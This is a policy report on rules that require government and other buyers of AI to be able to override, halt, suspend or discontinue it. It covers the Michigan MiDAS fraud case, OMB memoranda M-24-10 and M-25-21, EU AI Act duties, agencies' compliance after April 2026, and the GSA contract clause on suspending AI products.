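# Rules that require buyers of AI to be able to override and stop it

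## What the rules cover and what stopping an AI system can mean

Governments and financial supervisors increasingly tell organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to keep the power to overrule and stop it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum known as M-25-21, requires US federal agencies to stop using certain AI that falls short of minimum safeguards. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for much of the federal government, has written a right to suspend use into its AI contracts. The European Union's AI Act contains duties on override and interruption that do not apply yet. Bank supervisors publish guidance on the models banks use, and EU trading law requires firms to be able to cancel an algorithm's orders at once.

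The buyer is the organisation that acquires an AI system and uses it in its work. The supplier is the firm that sells the system, whether or not it developed the underlying model. They may agree that the buyer must be able to "stop" the system but mean different things by "stop".

### Four ways to stop one system

Suppose a state benefits agency buys a tool that reads unemployment claims and flags the ones that look fraudulent. The supplier runs the tool on its own servers, the flags arrive overnight, and each flag freezes a payment.

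Overriding the tool means disregarding, replacing or reversing a particular output or action while the system keeps running. For example, a caseworker opens a flagged claim, sees that an employer entered the wrong dates, and releases the money. The tool still scores every other claim by the same method and may well repeat the mistake the next night.

Halting an AI system means interrupting it while it is running so that it takes no further action. For example, an operator might stop a run after noticing that the system is freezing every claim from one county. This requires a technical control and a person with access to it. If the supplier hosts the system, the supplier may hold the control, and the agency may be able to halt the system only by telephoning the supplier.

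An organisation can also suspend or discontinue use, which means it stops relying on a system temporarily or permanently. For example, the head of the agency might tell staff to assess claims by hand until someone has found the error. This doesn't require a stop button, and the tool may keep producing flags that nobody reads. But the agency needs enough trained people to do the work without the tool, and it may no longer have them after a few years of automation.

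The agency can also end the contract, which a contracting officer can do even if the system has no halt control. If the contract has a notice period, the tool can go on freezing payments until that period ends. Suspending use of the system leaves the contract in force, and fees may still fall due. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of its contract terms that has since been superseded, treated suspension and termination separately. One paragraph gave the government a right to suspend use until the supplier fixed performance problems, and another dealt with the costs of taking a system out of service after the government had terminated the contract.

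A halt is not always safe, either. If the tool stops halfway through a run with payments frozen, claimants go without money until someone intervenes. Some rules therefore call for a fail-safe, a mechanism that puts a system into a low-harm state when something goes wrong. In the example, it might release any payment the tool had not finished checking. A few laws go further and explicitly require a kill function, a technical control that stops a system's activity at once. For a buyer, controllability is the extent to which it can override a system, halt it and take it out of use in practice, whatever is promised in the contract or manual.

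### What happened in Michigan

In 2011, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency and its private contractors began developing software to run the state's unemployment benefits and automate as much of the claims process as possible. The system, called MiDAS, went live in October 2013. According to the case summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it used logic trees that led to a fraud finding if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers.

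Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* recounts the case of Carmelita Colvin, a former cleaning worker who received a letter in 2014 stating that she had committed fraud and owed more than $13,000. She had been eligible for her benefits. An override would have settled her case but would not have helped the thousands of others in the same position.

Around August 2015 the agency's director had the automatic fraud findings shut off because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. In the terms above, she discontinued one function, and her staff halted it. But MiDAS also mailed monthly payment notices, set up payment plans and initiated the interception of tax refunds, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The official who led the collection unit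 had no part in deciding who had committed fraud, and she lacked the power to stop collection. Shutting off new findings did not by itself cancel the old ones or the debts based on them. According to an earlier opinion from the same court, one claimant learned from a letter that the authorities had seized her 2015–2016 tax refunds over false fraud findings.

Litigation was a slow substitute for a working way to stop the system. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two of the agency's supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases broke clearly established law. Thousands of wrongly accused people did obtain a $20 million settlement, but the press coverage cited by STPP (2024), a technology policy programme at the University of Michigan, dates from January 2024, more than eight years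 after the shut-off.

MiDAS also shows a limit of the newer rules. The memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget binds federal agencies, not states, and its definition of AI excludes systems that run entirely on rules people have defined. A set of logic trees would probably fall outside that definition. A fraud detector trained on past cases and bought by a federal agency would be covered, although a claimant who received a wrong letter would hardly notice which kind of software was involved. The memorandum presumes such a use to be high-impact AI, its category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

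### Whom a rule binds

A mandate is a rule that binds the buyer or its purchase. It can be a law, an executive directive or a contract clause. M-25-21 is a directive to buyers that governs agencies' own use of AI. It creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a person wrongly flagged by an agency's tool has no claim under it. It affects suppliers indirectly, through their contracts. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that a companion memorandum requires AI contracts to comply with the same minimum practices.

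The EU AI Act instead divides responsibility between the supplier and the buyer. Its human-oversight provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the supplier to design a high-risk AI system so that people can override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". (The Act's high-risk category includes uses with serious consequences for health, safety or fundamental rights.) Under a separate provision, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the buyer must assign competent people to oversee the system and must suspend its use in some circumstances. Neither duty achieves much alone, because the buyer's staff need both a means of stopping the system, which the supplier must build, and the authority to use it.

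The Act calls the supplier a "provider" and the buyer a "deployer". Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an agency that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name is itself a provider. A government that commissions custom software, as Michigan did, could therefore have both sets of duties. The same definitions include two ways of stopping a system that the buyer need not initiate. A recall applies to a system that buyers already have, and aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market.

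In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their fifteen-year-old supervisory guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or misjudges its position because a model is wrong or misused. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards and says supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. A footnote adds that they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's accompanying letter, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), is slightly more guarded and says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A bank's lawyers can read this as permission to ignore the guidance, but its risk managers may not, because they expect examiners to ask how the bank controls its models.

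A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. The White House memorandum describes its contents as guidance, but it states what agencies "must" do, and it binds them because it is an instruction from the centre of the executive branch.

### How an organisation buys AI

These rules take effect, or fail to, at particular stages of a purchase. The buyer first sets requirements for what the system should do and under what conditions. It then invites bids, compares them and signs a contract with the chosen supplier. Before the system goes live, the buyer tests it and either accepts or rejects it. Once the system is in use, the buyer monitors it.

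*Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement*, from the IEEE Standards Association, the standards arm of a professional body for engineers, argues that traditional government purchasing no longer suits AI. According to the association's summary, the standard redefines the stages for public bodies as problem definition, planning, solicitation, critical evaluation of the technology and contract execution. This puts more of the scrutiny before the contract is signed, when a buyer has the most leverage over a supplier.

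If the benefits agency leaves a halt control out of its requirements, suppliers will price their bids without one, and adding it later will mean a contract change at the supplier's price. If the contract gives the agency no way to monitor the system, the agency may not learn that it has a reason to stop it. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies that cannot see a supplier's code or data to test by other means, such as querying the service and checking the results. During acceptance testing, such queries can reveal wrong flags, but only trying to halt the system will show whether it halts on command and what state it leaves the payments in.

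### Why the source of the demand matters

Some buyers ask for all this. The central question is whether they ask for controllability because rules make them or because they would want it anyway. A benefits agency has its own reasons to want a tool it can switch off, including the risk of lawsuits, bad press and the cost of correcting thousands of errors. It also has reasons not to bother, since controls cost money and the errors mostly hurt people other than those who approve the purchase.

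In Michigan, it is hard to tell whether the agency acted on its own judgement or under federal pressure. The director shut off automatic fraud findings after warnings from her own staff, and in September 2015 she was still arguing to the US Department of Labor that no federal rule forbade them, which suggests that the decision was the agency's own. But the department had begun reviewing the agency's practices at around the same time, and in November it formally found that such findings violated federal regulations.

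Whether demand rests on a rule matters because such demand can vanish when the rule changes, and these rules change often. M-25-21 rescinded and replaced a memorandum from the previous administration, though much of the content survived. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both administrations' memoranda to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia, which suggests that some of the demand is older than the rules. In the EU, a July 2026 amendment moved the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This gave sixteen extra months to any supplier that was building a stop function only to comply with the law. The Slovenian regulator's summary, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, puts the start for other high-risk systems as late as 2028. GSA's contract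 clause is even less secure. It is a deviation from the agency's purchasing regulation, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) notes that it remains policy only until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule.

The regimes differ in whom they bind and which kind of stop they specify. The GSA clause also has a flow-down, a term the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains which subcontractors the flow-down covers.

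| Regime | Whom it binds | Kind of stopping it names |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI-use memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Federal agencies, as buyers | Discontinuing use; a fail-safe where practicable |
| GSA contract clause (effective 19 October 2026) | The supplier as main contractor, and some subcontractors | Suspending use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest) | The supplier | Override; halt in a safe state |
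| EU AI Act, Article 26 (same dates) | The buyer | Suspending use |
| US bank guidance on model risk (April 2026) | Nobody formally; supervisors may act on unsafe practices | Limits on a model's use; adjustments to its output |
| EU law on algorithmic trading | Trading firms | Kill function |

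## The duty of US federal agencies to stop using noncompliant AI

Since December 2020, presidents and the Office of Management and Budget have told US federal agencies to stop using AI that does not meet set standards. The instruction began as a principle with no deadline. In 2024 it became an order with a deadline, and in 2025 a new administration reissued it in a shorter text with broader exceptions. The wording matters for controllability because an agency can stop using a tool without being able to halt it.

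### From a principle to an order

Trump's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) set nine principles for civilian agencies. Under one of them, agencies "shall" test their AI applications regularly, but only "should" have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use or with the order. All three verbs refer to whole applications, so superseding an application means replacing it rather than overriding an individual output. The order doesn't specify whether deactivation requires a control that halts a running system or only a decision to stop using it.

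A separate part of the order required agencies to list their AI uses in an annual inventory. Within 120 days of finishing it, they had to plan either to make each noncompliant application comply or to retire it. They then had to "strive" to carry out the plans within another 180 days, subject to existing resources. The order set no consequence for failing to do so and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

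Friedler and Selbst point out that neither President Biden nor President Trump rescinded the order. In 2022, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to consider the order's principles when writing guidance on agencies' use of AI.

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, issued that guidance in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety, "or else stop using" it. A November 2023 draft had set the deadline at 1 August 2024. OMB added four months after many commenters called that date too aggressive, according to its response to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). An agency that still could not comply could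 request an extension of up to one year for a particular use.

M-25-21 replaced Young's memorandum on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to comply. The duty to stop using noncompliant AI had already formally fallen due under the earlier memorandum, and the new deadline was 3 April 2026. M-25-21 was still in force in late summer 2026, when the federal personnel agency issued advice on how to apply it.

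### What the change of administration kept and dropped

Friedler and Selbst compared the two memoranda and found more continuity than one would expect given the politics. (Friedler worked on the Biden memorandum, so she has some stake in its survival.) The later memorandum kept the definition of AI, the post of Chief AI Officer (the official in each agency who oversees compliance), and the rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. The text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700, so it is hard to tell whether some cuts reflect a change of policy or only a wish for brevity.

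Other cuts clearly changed the substance. Agencies no longer have to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, or offer them a way to opt out in favour of a human. The new memorandum drops the words "equity" and "bias" and refers only to discrimination that is already unlawful. It also removes election systems and a range of educational uses from the list of presumptively risky AI. It merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into the high-impact category, and has no equivalent of the one-year extension.

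The current rule's central phrase, "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", comes from a paragraph on discrimination in Young's memorandum, where it applied if an agency could not sufficiently mitigate the discrimination. The 2025 drafters removed that paragraph and used the same words for the general duty. Young had also told agencies to stop using AI "as soon as is practicable" if its risks exceeded an acceptable level and the agencies could not reduce those risks enough. The Office of Management and Budget kept a version of this instruction in the covering pages of M-25-21, where it tells agencies to stop using AI if proper risk mitigation is impossible.

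### Which uses count as high-impact

The duty to stop applies only to high-impact AI. To qualify, an AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to employment or credit, access to critical government services, and human health and safety. Because the wording is "a" principal basis, an output can qualify even if an official also weighs other evidence. According to the Office of Management and Budget, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. However, a footnote allows that AI may form part of a sensitive decision process without its output being a principal basis for the result.

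The memorandum lists fifteen categories that it presumes to be high-impact. They include the safety functions of critical infrastructure, the movements of robots, medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of asylum seekers, and the screening of job applicants.

The presumption is weaker than it looks because it applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision. The agency must decide whether its AI meets that test, which is the hardest question, before it can use the list. Young's earlier memorandum applied the presumption to AI used "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. Software that flags patients for a doctor's attention plainly influences what happens to them, but it may not be a principal basis for their treatment. The newer wording therefore gives agencies more room to argue over borderline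 uses. Friedler and Selbst judge that the set of covered AI stayed largely the same, which is fair, but only as a description of the subjects on the list.

### The minimum practices and the deadline

For each high-impact use, the Office of Management and Budget requires an agency to:

- test the AI before deployment and prepare plans to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency and the signature of the person who accepts the risk;
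- monitor performance and adverse effects while the AI is in use;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe in some circumstances;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Most of these requirements are procedures, and Friedler and Selbst explain why. They call the memoranda "intermediate instruments", documents that turn broad principles into steps an agency can take. Agencies reported more than two thousand AI uses in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. OMB's one technical office could not judge them all, and it lacks the medical or legal expertise that many would need. It can check whether an agency has done an assessment, but it largely relies on the agency's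 own experts to judge the quality of the AI.

The duty to stop applies to an accurate tool that has not had an independent review, because it is noncompliant, but may not apply to a poor tool with complete paperwork. The covering pages partly address this. If high-impact AI is "not performing at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to discontinue its use until it complies. But the pages do not define an appropriate level, and they require only that the agency have a plan.

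The deadline is also less clear than most accounts suggest. The main text gives agencies 365 days to document the practices, while a table of actions at the end gives the same period for implementing them. The order to stop follows, with no date of its own: if a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Press coverage treated 3 April 2026 as the date by which agencies had to comply or stop, which is the natural reading of the two provisions together.

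The sentence requiring agencies to stop using noncompliant AI has no qualifier such as "where practicable" or "where appropriate". Because it concerns use, an agency can comply through a management decision alone. The memorandum applies to the AI functionality, not the whole information system around it, so a benefits office could drop a fraud detector and keep the software that pays claims. The memorandum does not explain what it means to stop "safely". For a benefits tool, it would be sensible to read the word as covering people whose payments the tool had already frozen.

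### A fail-safe only when practicable

The Office of Management and Budget is much less strict about technical means of stopping AI. It requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". Both conditions weaken the duty, because a supplier may have built a product so that adding a fail-safe is impracticable, and an agency that has never used fail-safes has no existing practice for one to be consistent with.

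Impracticability excused an agency from having a fail-safe under the 2025 wording, but the 2024 wording worked almost in reverse. Young told agencies to identify the decisions that AI may not take without additional human oversight. When immediate human intervention in such a decision was not practicable, the agency had to ensure that the AI had a fail-safe, which stood in for a person who could not act in time.

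A footnote to the current sentence gives the example of an AI-enabled safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Requiring a person to approve its activation would defeat its purpose, much as an automatic brake would be useless if it waited for the driver's consent. The agency must still work out suitable oversight and accountability. The example is sensible, but it would suit the 2024 wording better, because it explains why human approval may be impracticable, while the current sentence is about whether a fail-safe is practicable.

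Even a perfect fail-safe might act automatically and give the operator no way to halt the system. M-25-21 requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability," which could be read to include a halt control, since stopping a running system is a form of intervention. But the memo does not explicitly require one, so an agency that can withdraw a tool only by telling its staff to stop opening it has a good argument that it complies.

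### The ways out

An agency that wants to keep using AI without all the minimum practices has several lawful options. The simplest is to determine that the use is not high-impact. Under Young's memorandum, only the Chief AI Officer could take a use out of a presumed category, based on a documented risk assessment, and could not delegate the decision. Now "an appropriate agency official" can do so and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, according to the Office of Management and Budget. The Chief AI Officer can later reverse the decision, and the agency must publish a summary of the determination where law and policy allow.

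Pilot programs are exempt too. They must be limited in scale and duration, though the memorandum sets no figure for either. The Chief AI Officer must certify each pilot, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible.

If an agency accepts that a use of AI is high-impact, its Chief AI Officer may waive one or more requirements for that specific application. The officer must first find, in writing, that meeting them would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that it is still valid. Commenters on the 2023 draft of Young's memorandum had worried that one official would have too much discretion,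 and some wanted time limits or no waivers at all. OMB responded by requiring the annual certification and the publication of summaries. M-25-21 keeps both requirements, and a waiver can still continue indefinitely if the officer certifies it each year.

Agencies have used their discretion over waivers differently. The National Archives lets its Chief AI Officer grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson, "A rule that comes with its own off switch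 is not a rule". He objected that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire.

The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the department should still have to follow M-25-21's procedure when it waives a minimum practice for high-impact AI. Bowman's objection is stronger for the department's own prohibitions. M-25-21 does not list banned uses, so its safeguards for waivers do not clearly protect a ban that exists only in the directive. This may soon matter in practice, because in the same month Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive.

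### A hiring tool under the rules

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, although pre-employment screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. An agency might, for example, buy a tool that summarises each application and recommends whom to interview. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), the tool's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the tool's work. In OPM's view, the official's review supplies the decision's "own justification". OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a use.

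Whether that holds depends on what the official reads. If 400 people apply and the tool recommends 20, a manager might study those 20 files closely and choose well among them, but nobody has independently reviewed the other 380. For those applicants, the recommendation looks very much like a principal basis for the decision, and perhaps the only one. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, made a similar objection to Alder. He called the advice a generally positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions, but he was concerned that summaries and recommendations could strongly affect who gets hired even though none of the minimum practices applied. He had seen the same logic in many agencies' inventories.

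If the agency accepts OPM's reading, an official documents the determination and the duty to stop never arises. If it treats the tool as high-impact, it must test the tool, assess its impact, monitor it, train its recruiters and, when appropriate, offer rejected applicants a human review. The cuts made in 2025 matter here because M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell applicants that AI contributed to their rejection. Someone who doesn't know about the tool is unlikely to appeal.

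If nobody has completed the independent review by 3 April 2026, the agency must stop using the recommendations unless its Chief AI Officer can justify a waiver. Delay alone would be a weak justification, since recruiters can read applications themselves.

### Defence and intelligence

Parts of the government are exempt from the duty to stop. The Office of Management and Budget excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. It also exempts the intelligence agencies from the high-impact rules, though it encourages them to follow the minimum practices. The Defense Department is only partly exempt. M-25-21 covers its ordinary administrative AI, but the department does not have to list individual uses in an inventory, so outsiders have little means of checking compliance.

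Commenters on the 2023 draft feared that agencies would label immigration or law enforcement systems as national security systems to exempt them from the memorandum. OMB replied that the executive order behind the memorandum required it to exclude national security systems, and that federal law limits which systems qualify.

For national security systems, M-25-21 refers agencies to other policies. The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The executive order for civilian agencies used the verbs "disengage" and "deactivate" ten months later. The department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use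 of force. It also calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. As written, the weapons directive comes closer to requiring a halt control than M-25-21 does.

The current status of these defence rules is harder to establish. M-25-21 cited the directive as governing policy in April 2025. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and form deeper partnerships with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That pressure does not by itself repeal the weapons directive or the ethical principle, but the 2025 citation is not evidence that either remains unchanged in late 2026.

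### Authority without set penalties

One commenter on the 2023 draft doubted that OMB had statutory authority to order agencies to stop using AI. OMB cited two laws in reply. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to issue a memorandum to agencies on their use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 directs it to address issues relevant to "appropriate use" and the protection of privacy and government data. OMB also said it has long had the power to set binding policy on how agencies manage information technology.

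Neither law mentions an order to stop, at least in the passages OMB quoted, so the argument relies on general wording. It is still reasonable, because a power to set binding conditions on the use of technology would mean little if agencies could ignore them. The argument also survived President Trump's revocation of the Biden executive order that had prompted M-24-10, because the statutes remained. If a court blocks one provision of M-25-21, the rest is intended to stay in force.

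Some commenters wanted OMB to enforce the requirements by making budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies but saw no need to commit to particular penalties in advance. M-25-21 sets no penalties either. OMB can ask an agency for its documentation, and the public can read what the agency publishes.

Canada relies more than the United States on approval before use. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as Friedler and Selbst describe it, a department answers a questionnaire about the stakes of a decision, the system's capabilities and how far its effects can be reversed. The answers produce a risk score, which the department can lower by describing mitigation measures. The score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements for review, notice, human oversight and explanation. An assistant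 deputy minister can approve systems at the two lowest levels, but the third requires approval from the head of the department and the fourth from the Treasury Board, OMB's Canadian counterpart. Friedler and Selbst regard this approval as the only solid barrier to deployment. A Canadian department can offset one risk against another to reach a lower level, whereas a US agency must meet every minimum practice, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. However, the riskiest Canadian systems need approval from outside the department, while a US agency can approve its own systems.

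### What happened after 3 April 2026

The best evidence on compliance comes from a reporters' survey of 28 agencies, described in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The survey combines agencies' statements with the inventories they published around the deadline.

| Agency | High-impact uses reported | What the agency did or reported |
|---|---|---|
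| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Completed the compliance entries for all 90; retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | 1 | Paused or discontinued any use below standard, but gave no number |
| NASA | 1 | Removed noncompliant uses, but gave no number; had not finished an independent review of the remaining one |
| State | 2 | Retired a third after a pilot; listed no appeal process for the other two |
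| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not yet met all the requirements; relabelled another use as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 deployed, before relabelling | Relabelled both as not high-impact |
| GSA | Unknown, as its inventory has no risk levels | Terminated nothing for noncompliance |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None | Identified no high-impact uses |
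| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | No updated inventory | Did not respond to the reporters |

FedScoop gives no government-wide count of high-impact, compliant or discontinued uses, and the inventories are too uneven to add up. Among the individual cases it identifies, agencies withdrew five uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and relabelled three. The five are not clear examples of agencies stopping a use because the duty required it. Agencies may redeploy the uses they moved back once the paperwork is complete, and the use that the State Department retired was a pilot, which could have been exempt.

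Relabelling an AI use is sometimes justified. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These are general office tools, and much of what people do with them affects nobody's rights. But readers can't tell from the published label alone whether the department was correcting an overcautious entry or avoiding work.

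The Environmental Protection Agency's entry is the clearest sign of weak enforcement. After the deadline, the agency had a deployed high-impact use that did not meet all the requirements. Under the plain wording of M-25-21, it should have stopped using the AI or obtained a waiver. Instead, a spokesperson described an effort still under way and promised "any necessary corrective actions". NASA's spokesperson said that proper guardrails were in place for its one high-impact use, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete.

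Waivers were rare. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report any they grant, but most inventories did not mention them. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool for searching documents. The department classed that tool as not high-impact, which would mean it did not need a waiver. The small number of waivers does not show that agencies met the requirements, because an agency that relabels a use or lets the deadline pass has no reason to ask for one.

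The agencies reported all these figures themselves, and a completed entry shows only that the agency filled it in. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses AI to help review colonoscopies and breast exams, supplied entries on 90 uses, but they do not show how good its tests of the AI were or whether a clinician could stop a system during a procedure.

The largest gaps are in law enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, which explains some of the delay. But agencies had known the deadline for a year and had worked with similar rules since March 2024. The department's high-impact uses of AI include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their faces against a database. Without an updated inventory, the public could not tell whether the app met the minimum practices, had a waiver or should have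 been out of use.

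## Contract terms that let a government buyer suspend an AI product

M-25-21 binds the agency, not its supplier. Even after an agency tells its staff to stop using a hosted AI tool, the tool may keep reading any agency mailboxes it is connected to until someone disconnects it. The supplier also controls much of the information the agency needs to decide whether to stop using the tool, including logs, test access and news of changes to the model. The agency can carry out its duty under M-25-21 far more easily if the contract gives it matching rights against the supplier.

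Standard federal contracts for commercial products have long let the government terminate for its own convenience if it pays for the work done so far. Termination is poorly suited to a fault that takes two weeks to fix, because the agency may have to run a new purchase to get the tool back. A right to suspend use lets the agency keep the contract while it waits for the repair.

### What OMB requires in AI contracts

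OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, its instructions on buying AI, on the same day in April 2025 as M-25-21. The instructions apply to solicitations issued at least 180 days later, and to renewals of older contracts after that point. Contracts for high-impact AI must allow for the minimum practices, so the supplier has to accept testing and monitoring after the sale. OMB also tells agencies to avoid depending on one supplier by including terms on moving data and models elsewhere, and to ask for notice before a supplier adds new AI features. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* links the same memorandum to GSA's ban on using government data to train large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts.

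These terms cover much of what an agency needs to find out that a tool is failing. However, the memorandum only lists subjects for a contract to address and does not supply the clauses. The law firm Bradley (2026) reads M-25-22 as directing all agencies to adopt requirements similar to GSA's. GSA's wording matters most in practice because other agencies order through its contracts.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

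GSA released the first draft of its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026. It planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order. The draft required the supplier to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", but it gave details only for traceability. A system that retrieved documents, reasoned in steps or acted as an agent had to summarise the steps it took, explain why it routed a request to a particular model, and link to the sources it used. The draft did not specify a stop control, a response time or a safe state, so a supplier could have argued that a button for rejecting a proposed answer met the intervention requirement.

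Agencies and suppliers could agree to change some parts of the March draft for an individual order, including the terms on intellectual property, data export and notice of changes. They could not agree to change the paragraphs on human oversight and suspension.

Industry objected to the draft's breadth, and GSA published a second version on 17 June. It invited comments until 3 August in the official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The new draft applied only to LLMs that process government data, but it covered more contracts. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June version would apply to all contracts that GSA administers, whereas the March version was tied to the Schedule. GSA issued the final text at the end of September, made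 it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October and planned to add it to the Schedule on 6 November.

| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or where incidental | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | At any time |
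| Other firms in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for every AI service provider | Four sets of duties, one for each role | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning | No cap | Capped; only after notice and a failure to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final suspension wording puts the buyer in a much stronger position. Both drafts made the right to suspend depend on a performance issue, so a supplier could dispute that one existed or insist that it had already fixed it. The final right, which Will quotes, has no such condition. An agency that has not completed the independent review required by M-25-21 can now suspend a tool even if it works well. The drafts gave the agency no clear right to do this, even though its internal duty required it to stop using the tool.

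The narrower scope weakened that position for other products. M-25-21 covers fraud detectors, face recognition and software that scores job applicants, and many of these tools contain no language model. The March draft would have covered those tools too. An agency that buys one through GSA now has to negotiate its own right to suspend it. M-25-22 gives the agency a reason to ask for that right but doesn't supply the contract language.

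GSA closed one gap from its June draft, which had exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. That exemption left it unclear whether the clause covered an office assistant built into a document editor. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists LLM-enabled document and productivity tools among the products the final clause covers.

Older contracts do not automatically gain the right to suspend an AI product. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers decide whether to add new terms to a contract already signed. The accompanying rules require "appropriate consideration" for such a change, which means the supplier must get something in return. An agency that bought a chatbot in 2025 may therefore have to pay for the right to suspend it, or wait for the next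 contract.

### What became of "intervention"

The final clause kept a weaker traceability requirement. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a paragraph that requires a summary of the system's intermediate actions, routing decisions, retrieval sources and any access by human reviewers. The supplier must provide this summary only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. GSA added a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the system lacks a required capability when the agency awards the contract, the supplier may use its best efforts to develop one and offer an interim means until then.

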